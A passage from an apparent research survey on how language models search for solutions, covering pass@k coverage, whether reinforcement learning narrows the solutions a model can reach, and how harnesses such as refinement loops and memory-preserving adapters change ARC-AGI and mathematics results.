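Measured gains are much smaller than the one in the top row, partly because the models measured started from a much higher success rate. The median model in the collection of Hariri and colleagues gained about four percentage points for each doubling of attempts, or about eight points for a fourfold increase, compared with 47 points in the example.

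Another run can still be worthwhile. ARC Prize lists which of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles DeepSeek V4 Flash solved at each effort level. Of the first 30, it solved 18 at maximum effort and 18 at high effort, but only 15 were the same, so the two runs together solved 21. On the private version of the benchmark, a run at maximum effort cost about four cents per puzzle, so a second run could add coverage for a few cents more per puzzle, provided that the system could tell which answer was right.

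### Why users and developers keep the savings

Users often want answers sooner, and efficiency gains can go into speed instead of wider search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model's efficiency as a gain in speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Inside AI's Need for Speed* covers several products sold on speed, including OpenAI's Ultrafast and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which produces about 300 tokens a second. Parallel computation can also be used for speed. GPT-5.6's Ultra setting runs four subagents, and Raschka expects it to score about the same as the Max setting because the subagents are there to finish the work faster. The four subagents could instead have tried different approaches to the same problem.

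Training gives developers little reason to spend efficiency gains on wider search. The verifier scores each attempt separately and gives no extra credit for a method that the other attempts missed. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten with one method earns an average reward of 0.9, and learning a second method that works equally well would not raise that average.

Many tasks also have no verifier. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question it answers correctly 10% of the time. On average 1.6 attempts are right, so a wrong answer that comes up three times will usually win a vote. The problem is worse for contracts or business plans, since no two drafts will match and only a person can choose among them. Reading 16 drafts may then take more time than they save.

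Wider search is most worthwhile when answers are valuable and easy to check. By the economic standard, if an attempt costs a quarter as much, it is worth making at a quarter of the chance of success. A buyer who wants solutions should therefore spend some of the saving on problems that used to have too low a chance of being solved to justify an attempt.

Contests with a fixed computing budget give entrants no reason to leave any of it unused. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize 2026, which limits hardware and time and allows no internet access. Frieder shrank a model of 176 billion parameters by removing some of its specialised components and storing others in three bits per number. A small model trained to guess the next tokens sped up text generation. These savings let several independent agents run in parallel, each writing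 and testing programs in its own workspace. Another step then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, using four graphics cards for twelve hours. Frieder credits the combination of many choices and does not single out the parallel agents, so we can't tell from the score how much the wider search contributed.

### One prompt each for 4,000 problems

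OpenAI spread computation across many problems in its mathematics release of October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that an unreleased model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and produced solutions or progress on 372 (about 9%). Even with a single prompt, the system may have tried many approaches before it returned an answer.

To solve as many problems as possible, it makes sense to spread attempts widely across them. A failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard for the model, so it is usually better to try a new problem next. This works as long as there are untried problems of similar difficulty. It doesn't help a mathematician who cares about one particular problem among the 3,628 that remain.

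We also can't tell from a 9% success rate how many of the unsolved problems the model could solve on another try. A second pass over them would solve about 340 more if each problem had the same 9% chance, but none if the model had a reliable approach to the 372 it solved and no approach to the rest. Mathematics is a good field for testing this because a machine can check a formal proof. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

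### Better guidance instead of more breadth

There is a strong case against worrying about whether efficiency gains are spent on wider search. The goal is to find a right answer, and a better-guided solver should examine fewer wrong ones. The 20-step solution takes about 1,250 attempts when each step succeeds 70% of the time, but only about eight at 90%. Using fewer tokens per attempt could not plausibly make up that 150-fold difference. On this view, examining fewer candidates is a sign of progress, and a developer with spare computation should use it to train a better guide for the search.

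Results on ARC-AGI support this. Vahdati and colleagues found that programs which searched ARC-AGI-1 without guidance rarely scored above 30%, while systems that used a neural network or learned rules of thumb to choose candidates reached 72–80%. They also describe two systems that used different amounts of guidance. Berman's evolves 40 candidate instructions per puzzle and scored 79.6% at $8.42. Pang's keeps a library of 538 programs learned from earlier puzzles, which cut the calls to its language model from 36 to ten per puzzle, and scored 77.1% at $3.97.

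Wider search also helps little as solutions get longer. Vahdati and colleagues put the average number of steps in a solution at 1.3 for ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 for ARC-AGI-2. With 100 possible operations at each step, a blind search needs 100 times the budget to go one step deeper. The fourfold saving in the example above would extend the search by only about a third of a step.

A model can cover a whole space without visiting each candidate. Hu and colleagues asked models which two variables in a table determined an outcome. As the table grew from 3 variables to 16, the number of possible pairs rose from 3 to 120, but the length of the reasoning chains grew only linearly with the number of variables, and the reasoning models stayed close to perfect. One observation can rule out dozens of pairs, so counting the candidates a model writes down would understate how much of the space it covered.

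ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and planned from them. In both set-ups with published costs, it also cost less at maximum effort than with no reasoning. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, and still sees that in brute-force approaches. But action counts measure only how much the model tried in the game. It could have considered and dropped many theories in its reasoning, which OpenAI does not show.

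The weakness of this case is that a good guide can be wrong about unusual problems. For example, training might turn a model with a 10% chance of solving any problem per attempt into one with a 60% chance on four problems in five and no chance on the fifth. With one attempt per problem, the new model solves 48% of the problems and the old one 10%. By the sixteenth attempt, the old model is ahead, at 81% against 80%, and with more attempts it approaches 100% while the new one stays at 80%. Most users would be right to prefer the new model, but a laboratory trying to solve an open problem might do better with the old one. The guided systems in the survey also kept some breadth, since every one that scored above 70% on ARC-AGI-1 still generated several hypotheses per puzzle.

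### Evidence that would settle it

Failed attempts would be more useful than successful ones for telling whether training has improved the model's guidance or only narrowed its search. With better guidance, successful chains of thought should get shorter because the model finds the right idea earlier, but it should still try many different approaches on problems it can't solve. If the search has only narrowed, failed chains will get shorter too, and separate failures on the same problem will share the same few ideas. Checking this requires full chains of thought from an older and a newer model on the same problems, with candidate solutions grouped by approach.

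Another test is to give the newer model the older model's token budget, using the extra tokens for more attempts at the problems it missed. A large rise in coverage would mean that users have been saving tokens but missing answers the model could have found, while little or no rise would mean that the model was already finding the solutions within its reach. The researcher should also run the older model on the same problems, because any that it solves and the newer model never does suggest that the newer model has lost the ability to find some solutions.

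Neither test would show that the length penalty was responsible, because two generations of models differ in many other ways. To isolate its effect, a developer would have to train two copies of one model, one with the penalty and one without, and compare their pass@k and number of approaches at equal total tokens. Developers could easily run this comparison. They could also publish how many parallel attempts they run for each answer, which would show whether the survey's likely explanation of the 390-fold fall is correct.

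## Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of solutions a model can reach?

In many tests since 2025 that compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on the same problems, the trained version solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, solved more with several hundred. If this pattern is general, training makes each attempt better but extra attempts less useful, so a user who uses saved tokens for more attempts benefits less from them.

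### Why the common route wins

RLVR learns only from attempts that the model makes. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which most of the experiments below use, the model makes a small group of attempts at each problem, often eight. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. If all eight fail, every attempt scores exactly the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces a success in only about 8% of groups, so the model rarely learns from the problems where it has the most room to improve.

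Something similar happens to different solutions of the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem by route A in 45% of its attempts and by route B in 5%, and gets it wrong in the other 50%. Nine out of ten correct attempts then use route A. In the simplest version of the update, the model keeps a score for each option, converts the scores into probabilities (with the softmax function), and on average changes each score by

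Δ*z* = *η* · *π* · (*r* − *r̄*)

Here *π* is the option's current probability, *r* is its reward (1 if correct, 0 if not), *r̄* is the average reward, which starts at 0.5, and *η* is the step size. The factor *π* appears because the model learns from an option only as often as it samples it. With a step size of 1, the score of route A rises by 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 and that of route B by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, while the score of the wrong answer falls by 0.25. Both routes earned the same reward, but A was nine times as common as B before the step and is eleven times as common after it. With many small steps, the probabilities change as follows:

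| Wrong attempts | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 10% | 86.5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 97.8% | 1.2% |

Route B gains slightly at first, because the wrong answer loses so much probability, but route A then displaces it. This happens only because some attempts fail. If every attempt succeeded, with 90% on A and 10% on B, each would earn the average reward and the split would not change.

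*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small case of this kind and also finds that reinforcement learning leads the route that was more likely at the start to dominate. By contrast, supervised training on one example of each route tends to make the rarer one more likely.

Training raised accuracy on this problem from 50% to 99%. But if the model carries its new preferences over to another problem that only route B can solve, its chance of trying route B on each attempt falls from 5% to 1.2%, and its chance of solving the problem in 64 attempts falls from 96% to 54%.

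### Models before and after training

Most later work responds to a 2025 study by Yue, Chen and colleagues. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained with RLVR. Six benchmarks covered mathematics, from school word problems to AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Others covered programming and questions about images. For these, the starting model had usually already been trained to follow instructions. Both versions made up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

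With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME, one trained model led its base model by nearly 30 percentage points at one attempt, and the base model still overtook it with more attempts.

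Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each version solved. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20, with 19 in common. These samples are small, and if gains and losses were equally likely, the AIME result of four losses and no gains, or the reverse, would occur by chance one time in eight. The crossing of the curves on one benchmark after another is better evidence.

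The base models may have solved some problems through lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind rare successes. Among the hardest school problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 out of 25 and the trained model for 23 out of 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature to match the randomness of the base model's output, but this helped only slightly.

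How much coverage a model loses depends on how long it trains. One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems outside its training set:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps brought most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 added 3.2 points to that accuracy but reduced coverage at 256 attempts by 4.4 points. By the end, the model covered about 43 fewer of the 821 problems. In an early-stage comparison of six training algorithms, only Reinforce++ covered slightly more of these problems than the base model (69.7%), though all six did so on an easier benchmark. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight also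 preserved more coverage, but the base model still eventually overtook the trained model.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what current RLVR can achieve. They support this by showing that the base model assigns a high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems. They also found that one method, training a model to imitate the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, let it solve more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

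### Learning one problem can harm another

The toy problem assumed that a preference learned on one problem carries over to others. Nguyen, La and colleagues looked for this effect in real models. A language model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with one changes the answers to all the rest. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of an answer *y*′ to some other problem *x*′ is approximately

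Δ log *π*(*y*′ | *x*′) ≈ *η* · *K* · *A*

where *A* measures how much better than average the rewarded attempt was. *K* measures whether the two answers pull the weights in the same direction. If *K* is negative, rewarding the first answer makes the second less probable.

The researchers trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, each base model wrote four attempts at every problem, and the researchers then tracked the probability that the model assigned to the correct attempts. That probability kept falling during training, an effect they call negative interference. The further it fell between two points in training, the more coverage at 128 attempts tended to fall. Coverage at 256 attempts, averaged over four benchmarks, dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps.

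The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems in plain language and others by writing code, two methods that look a lot like routes A and B. Plain language did better on the training problems, and the model moved steadily toward it during training. Performance suffered on Minerva, where code had been the better method.

The fix that Nguyen, La and colleagues propose, called SELF, makes two changes. The model learns only from problems where its single most probable answer is wrong, so easy problems no longer dominate the updates. SELF also adds a penalty that grows when the model gives low probability to answers the base model used to write. The more usual penalty looks only at what the trained model currently writes, so it hardly notices a route that has disappeared. On Minerva, the results were:

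| Model | Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 16.8% | 70.7% |
| | GRPO | 24.0% | 65.1% |
| | SELF | 23.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| | GRPO | 29.4% | 60.7% |
| | SELF | 30.4% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 8.3% | 49.3% |
| | GRPO | 15.8% | 50.7% |
| | SELF | 17.0% | 57.4% |

At the largest number of attempts, SELF had better coverage than GRPO in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks, and better coverage than the base model in nine. GRPO had better coverage than the base model in two. Narrowing therefore depends at least partly on which problems the model trains on and what the penalty protects, both of which a developer can change.

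### Forks in the training data

Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found the same loss of coverage in models that had learned only by imitating worked solutions. They attribute it to the solutions, which show the path that succeeded but seldom explain why the writer chose it over the alternatives. They call the point where the writer makes this choice a fork in the road. In the 2×2 puzzle, a solution that goes straight to the one-colour rule gives no reason for skipping the left-column rule.

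To isolate the effect, the researchers built a task with an obvious branching point. Each problem defined variables in terms of one another (*n* = 10, *m* = *n* + 12 and so on), forming two ten-step chains from the same starting point, and asked for the value at the end of one chain. A model working forwards has to pick a chain at the first step, before any written step shows which one leads to the target. Working backwards from the target avoids this choice. They fine-tuned two small models, of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on 6,400 problems in each style.

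The models that learned the backward solutions soon solved nearly every problem and continued to do so. For the models that learned the forward solutions, single-attempt accuracy kept improving, but coverage over many attempts rose and then fell. These models had become very confident in their first step, and were about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Committing to one chain per problem can raise accuracy on a single attempt but lower it over several. A model that picks between two chains with equal probability, and makes no other mistakes, succeeds 50% of the time on one attempt and 99.9% of the time within ten. A model that always picks the same chain for a given problem, and has the right one for 60% of problems, scores 60% however often it tries. Such a model has learned a cue that works slightly better than chance. Reordering the definitions without changing their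 meaning often made the models switch chains.

Adding one line to each forward solution prevented the loss. The line listed the variables the target depends on, then named the chain to follow. The smaller model scored 93% on one attempt and 100% within 32 attempts. A further test applied GRPO to models that had briefly trained on one style or the other. Coverage shrank in the models trained on the forward style but not in those trained on the backward style. So RLVR can cause narrowing, but in this task it did so only when the model had to guess which chain to follow.

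Coverage also depended on the mix of training examples. Models were trained on school mathematics, with half the solutions in plain language and half in code. Coverage over many attempts eventually fell sharply if each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, but stayed almost steady if each appeared with both.

Coverage lost this way seems recoverable. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues made fine-tuned models start each attempt with one of their eight most probable first words, chosen at random. This recovered much of the lost coverage without retraining, and generally worked better than raising the temperature. The models could still use the other approaches, but rarely started with them.

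### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

If a model still has its original solution routes after reinforcement learning, it might be possible to keep the accuracy gained from training without losing variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 120 AIME problems. Their method, RL-REPLACE, runs the base model and the trained model on the same text. When the two models' most probable next tokens differ, it uses the trained model's token. Otherwise it samples from the base model. With the smaller model, only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained version.

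| Model | Method | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.3% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| | Trained | 19.8% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| | RL-REPLACE | 19.0% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 19.8% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| | Trained | 28.3% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| | RL-REPLACE | 27.2% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

The hybrid kept nearly all of the accuracy on a single attempt and solved more problems than either model in 256 attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it led the trained version by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). It led the base model by 5.9 points, but that advantage is less certain because the interval ran from slightly below zero to 10.7. A simpler mixture, which used the trained model for 92% of whole attempts and the base model for the rest, solved only 61.5%, so the two models had to be combined within each attempt to gain coverage.

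The trained model's attempts were much more alike. Its sixteen attempts at a problem had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the hybrid. The trained model usually began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy, and the rest came from later choices. Those choices were hard to reproduce with a fixed rule. Inserting "Wait" at fixed kinds of places in the base model's text lowered accuracy from 10% to 4.5%.

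*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training reasoning models on a small budget, also reports that the changes from training are concentrated in a few tokens. Verma scored 2,048 tokens of mathematical working with a 14-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. Half of the total change fell on 5% of the tokens, nearly all of them at points where the base model had been unsure what to write next.

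RL-REPLACE is more an experiment than a practical product, since it runs two models for every token. Comparing models by number of attempts also favours the trained model, whose attempts in the 4-billion-parameter case averaged about 6,500 tokens, against about 3,250 for the base model. With the same number of tokens, the base model could make roughly twice as many attempts, and the two would perform equally well at about 64 attempts by the trained model instead of 256. Correcting for tokens would make that point come earlier in any comparison where training has lengthened the reasoning chains.

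Zhang and colleagues show that a trained model's own coverage can understate what it has learned, since its choices helped more in the base model's text than in its own. They do not claim that training created routes to a solution that the base model lacked.

### Can longer or better training widen the range?

Researchers led by Mingjie Liu have argued that the narrowing comes from too little reinforcement learning. They claim that their approach, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), expands the set of problems a model can solve. According to Verma, it combines more training steps, a wide variety of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model that the trained model is meant to stay close to.

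More steps alone don't seem to be enough, since coverage kept falling as training went on in studies by Yue and colleagues and by Nguyen, La and colleagues. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), however, found that coverage rose before it fell in the model it tested. It tested the model at eleven points during RLVR, with 320 attempts at each of 150 problems, and sorted the correct solutions by the kinds of operation they used. The base model found 18% of the workable kinds. The model found 54% after 50 steps and 25% after 275 steps, still more than the base model. Early training widened the range because the model began to solve problems it had almost never solved. Later training narrowed it. Of the 91 problems solved at step 50, 33 went unsolved at step 275, and the model solved no new ones.

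Verma's own test gave the kind of result people often cite against expansion, but it was very small. It compared Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after 200 steps of RLVR. Accuracy on one attempt rose by 2.1 points, while the share solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, or from 20 problems to 19. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has about an even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so losing one problem could easily be luck. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model missed. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of these results, but says the ProRL recipe remains untested.

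Both models used the same 16-bit number format, so a difference in format does not explain the result. The "Q4" in the trained model's label is the name of a run, not the common shorthand for weights compressed to four bits. The training recipe is a more serious concern. In Verma's other tests, the same trained model's score on AIME 2024 with long reasoning fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, while a version that trained only a small set of added weights, for half as many steps, stayed level at 46.7%. The pass@64 result may therefore reflect one damaging recipe more than a general effect of RLVR.

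The training data can also change whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers coverage. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3 model trained on mathematics gained coverage on the BoxNet benchmark and lost it on AIME 2024, although its single-attempt accuracy on AIME rose. Mathematical training moved coverage on AIME 2025 in opposite directions for Qwen and Google's Gemma. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed Qwen's result on a programming benchmark.

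Better-designed training would have to handle groups in which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR gets stuck because problems just beyond a model's reach give it no reward, so something outside the sampled attempts has to provide a first success. It proposes a curriculum. To see how a curriculum could help, suppose that a problem needs two steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time. About one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts would include a full solution. Easier problems that need only one of the steps would produce a success in about 8% of groups. If training on those raised each step to 50%, the model would solve the original problem a quarter of the time and could then learn from it directly.

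That would count as expansion under the paper's proposed test, which is whether problems that went unsolved in a large number of attempts become solvable within the same number. The base model could have combined the two steps by luck, but only about once in 10,000 attempts.

### What a crossing of the curves can prove

At large *k*, pass@k depends mainly on the hardest problems, so the base model must eventually overtake the trained model if training reduces the lowest success rate in the test, even for a single problem. For example, suppose a base model succeeds 5% of the time on each of 100 problems, and training raises the rate to 90% on 99 of them but lowers it to 1% on the last. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 89% and the base model 5%. The base model still overtakes it after about 112 attempts per problem, when both have solved 99.7%, but its lead never reaches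 0.2 percentage points.

So the size of the gap matters more than the crossing. The five-point gap that Yue and colleagues measured after 450 steps and the nine-point gap on Minerva are large enough to care about, but the 4-billion-parameter models of Zhang and colleagues are practically tied, at 61.6% and 61.4% with 256 attempts.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the base model eventually overtakes the trained model if training makes at least one problem harder and this drop in success falls on the problem with the lowest success rate. If every problem has backup strategies, the second condition fails and the curves need not cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise argues that a crossing is evidence of how training moved probability among problems but does not establish an absolute ceiling.

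If the base model finds a valid solution even once in 1,024 attempts, it could already reach that solution before training. If all 1,024 attempts fail, the solution may still be reachable, since by the rule of three the success rate is only probably below 0.3%. Training that raised the rate from one in a million to one in ten would look like a new ability, although the base model could have found the solution given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which tokens picked at random would eventually spell out a correct proof. A claim that training cannot go beyond the base model therefore needs to specify a number of attempts. The claim can be tested at 1,000 attempts, but with no limit it is trivially true of almost any model.

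Problem coverage also doesn't reveal how many methods survive training, and in the test by Lee and colleagues the two moved in opposite directions.

### Small models and large ones

The models in all of these experiments are small compared with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion, and the fork experiments used models of around one billion. The training runs were also short, often a few hundred steps on a few thousand to 40,000 problems, nearly all in mathematics. Frontier laboratories train on many more kinds of task, including long ones where the model uses tools and sees the results. Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction might give models new experience that they don't get from single attempts.

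It isn't clear how model size affects the loss of coverage. Nguyen, La and colleagues say that larger models tend to lose more, but their own figures are mixed. On AIME 2024, GRPO lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage by eight points and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's by three. A larger base model probably starts with more ways to solve each problem, so it has more strategies to fall back on but can also lose more of them.

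Frontier models have solved problems that nobody had solved before, so a trained model can reach new solutions within a practical budget. This doesn't establish that reinforcement learning expands the range of solutions, because each new model usually also differs from the last in its base model and data. Separating these effects would take the same before-and-after comparison at full scale, and only the laboratories can run it on models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, whose base versions are not public.

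## What does software that organises the search around a model add?

A harness is software around a model that stores notes, runs code, launches further attempts and picks among the answers. Unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't change the model's weights. If the same model solves far more problems in a better harness, the solutions were apparently already within its reach. One possible explanation is that the model had been searching too narrowly.

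This argument has two gaps. A harness can supply a solution from outside, for instance by giving the model a manual for the game it is about to play. A model can also miss a solution within its reach for reasons unrelated to how widely it searches. It may produce the right answer but be unable to confirm it, lose track of what it has already tried, or make a mistake tracing a program's output by hand. A harness can fix these problems with a verifier, a memory or a tool that runs code, but it widens the search only when it gets the model to consider more candidates.

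### A refinement loop on the 2×2 puzzle

Many harnesses for grid puzzles are refinement loops, which propose candidates, check them and revise them using the feedback. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe one that generates many candidate programs, analyses them for feedback, and repeats until a program gives the right output for every worked example.

In the 2×2 puzzle, the right rule is to fill the grid with the only colour that appears in it. A loop might start by prompting the model for three programs and running each on the examples.

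| Candidate program | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill with the bottom-left colour | Wrong | Right | Right | 2 of 3 |
| Fill with the top-left colour | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 of 3 |
| Copy the input | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 of 3 |

The harness sends the best program back to the model with a report that, on example 1, the program produced a grid of 0s instead of a grid of 1s. The model adds a condition so that the program uses the top-left colour when the bottom-left cell is empty, as it is in example 1. The new program fits all three examples, so the loop stops. But this is the left-column rule again, which wrongly leaves the test grid empty.

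The feedback helped by pointing to example 1, which a fresh attempt would have had no particular reason to examine. But a loop can only improve what its verifier measures, and here the candidate had already passed every check. More candidates could still help, because ARC-AGI allows two answers per test input. A harness that ran two separate loops could solve the puzzle by submitting both the left-column grid and the one-colour grid.

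It also matters whether the candidates are written in code or in English. A computer can run a Python program exactly, but a model has to apply a rule written in English, so a good rule can fail the check because the model made a mistake applying it. Berman nevertheless switched from Python to English for a later system (*How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*).

Most of the improvement from refinement comes in the first few turns. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a small system for ARC-AGI-2 that takes 3.7 refinement turns on average, from two on easy puzzles to eight on hard ones. The score of its best candidate rose from 0.42 to 0.58, 0.67 and then 0.71, so each turn added about half as much as the one before. These turns improve existing candidates, and a separate component adds breadth by choosing candidates that differ from one another, which makes the system's pass@k curve steeper.

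### What Poetiq's extra $30 bought

In late 2025 ARC Prize verified a refinement loop that Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2 the model alone scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle, and the loop raised this to 54% at $31. The loop cost 38 times as much per puzzle, and each additional puzzle solved cost about $131. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle.

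The same money would have paid for 38 ordinary runs of Gemini 3 Pro, which might have solved about as many puzzles. Thirty-eight runs is a little over five doublings, which would add about 21 points at the rate Hariri and colleagues measured, compared with Poetiq's 23. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from competition mathematics with different models, and it assumes that the solver recognises a correct answer when it has one. Still, the 23 points are not good evidence that the feedback helped, because they may have come mostly from extra attempts and a way of checking them.

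Other loops produced gains of a similar size on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to their makers. The AI company Imbue (2026) used a language model to mutate candidate programs and sampled the fitter ones more often. This method multiplied the score of Kimi K2.5 by 2.8 and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 1.8, and reached 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes a 350-line program that lets a model write and run Python as it works. The program added about 10 points for GPT-5.2 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

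Some of these gains probably come from running code rather than from a wider search. A model without tools has to work out in its chain of thought what each candidate rule does to a grid of up to 900 cells, and one slip can make a correct rule fail, much as in the Tower of Hanoi tests.

Better models soon made Poetiq's loop unnecessary for this benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat the loop's score in a plain run for less than a seven-hundredth of the cost. Chollet and colleagues had expected providers to build general forms of refinement into their own systems, though outsiders can't tell how much of DeepSeek's gain came from this. They noted that a loop works only when the model already knows enough about the subject and the task provides a signal to check against.

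### Spending attempts where they are needed

A harness can also give some problems more attempts than others. Most measurements of pass@k give every problem the same number, which wastes attempts on problems the model solves right away. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) starts with a small number of attempts at every problem and removes each problem as soon as it has a correct answer, so all further attempts go to the remaining problems.

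The paper's figures for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, show how many attempts a solver can save by stopping at the first success. One attempt per question solved 65.2% of them, and eight attempts solved 85.9%. Eight attempts at every question would total 1,584, but a solver that stops at the first success needs only about 509 to solve the same 170 questions. The remaining 1,075 attempts allow about 38 more for each of the 28 unsolved questions, which widens the search where a solution is still missing.

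The paper then changes the prompt for later attempts. For each unsolved question, it finds similar questions and adds the model's earlier answers to them, usually correct ones, to the prompt. This is meant to make the model more likely to give answers it would rarely give to the old prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, the model reached 85.9% after eight attempts without the similar questions. With them, it reached 85.9% after six attempts and 87.9% after eight, a gain of four questions.

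GPQA-Diamond is a weak test of this, though. Its questions have four options, so eight random guesses would include the right one 90% of the time. The paper also found consistent gains on mathematics and programming problems, where lucky guesses are much rarer. All of these experiments used an answer key to determine when a question was solved. In practice a solver would need a verifier, and an incomplete one would sometimes stop the solver too soon.

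### Forgetting between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of the same model weights scoring very differently in two harnesses. The benchmark measures efficiency by comparing the number of moves an agent needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. A harness that saves moves therefore raises the score even if the model completes no extra levels.

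In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's semi-private games and 13.3% on the 25 public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low performance to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters.

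OpenAI changed both settings: it kept the reasoning from one move to the next, and when the history grew too long it used compaction, which replaces old material with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later offered this kind of harness and published similar gaps.

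That harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses on the semi-private games in September 2026.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
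| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, the model scored 24 points more at maximum effort than at medium effort and cost 46% less. The cost fell because more thinking before each move meant fewer moves, and each move requires another call to the model. With the adapter, maximum effort made almost no difference to the score and cut the cost by only 10%. This is partly because the adapter scores had almost no room to rise, but it also suggests that much of the extra thinking in the standard harness went into recovering what the model had worked out earlier.

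At maximum effort, keeping the reasoning added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. The same weights could clearly produce the solutions, and the earlier failures were not due to a lack of breadth. If anything, a model with a memory examines fewer candidates in total, because it doesn't propose again what it has already ruled out. A larger share of those candidates is new, so strategy coverage per token can rise while the number of tokens falls.

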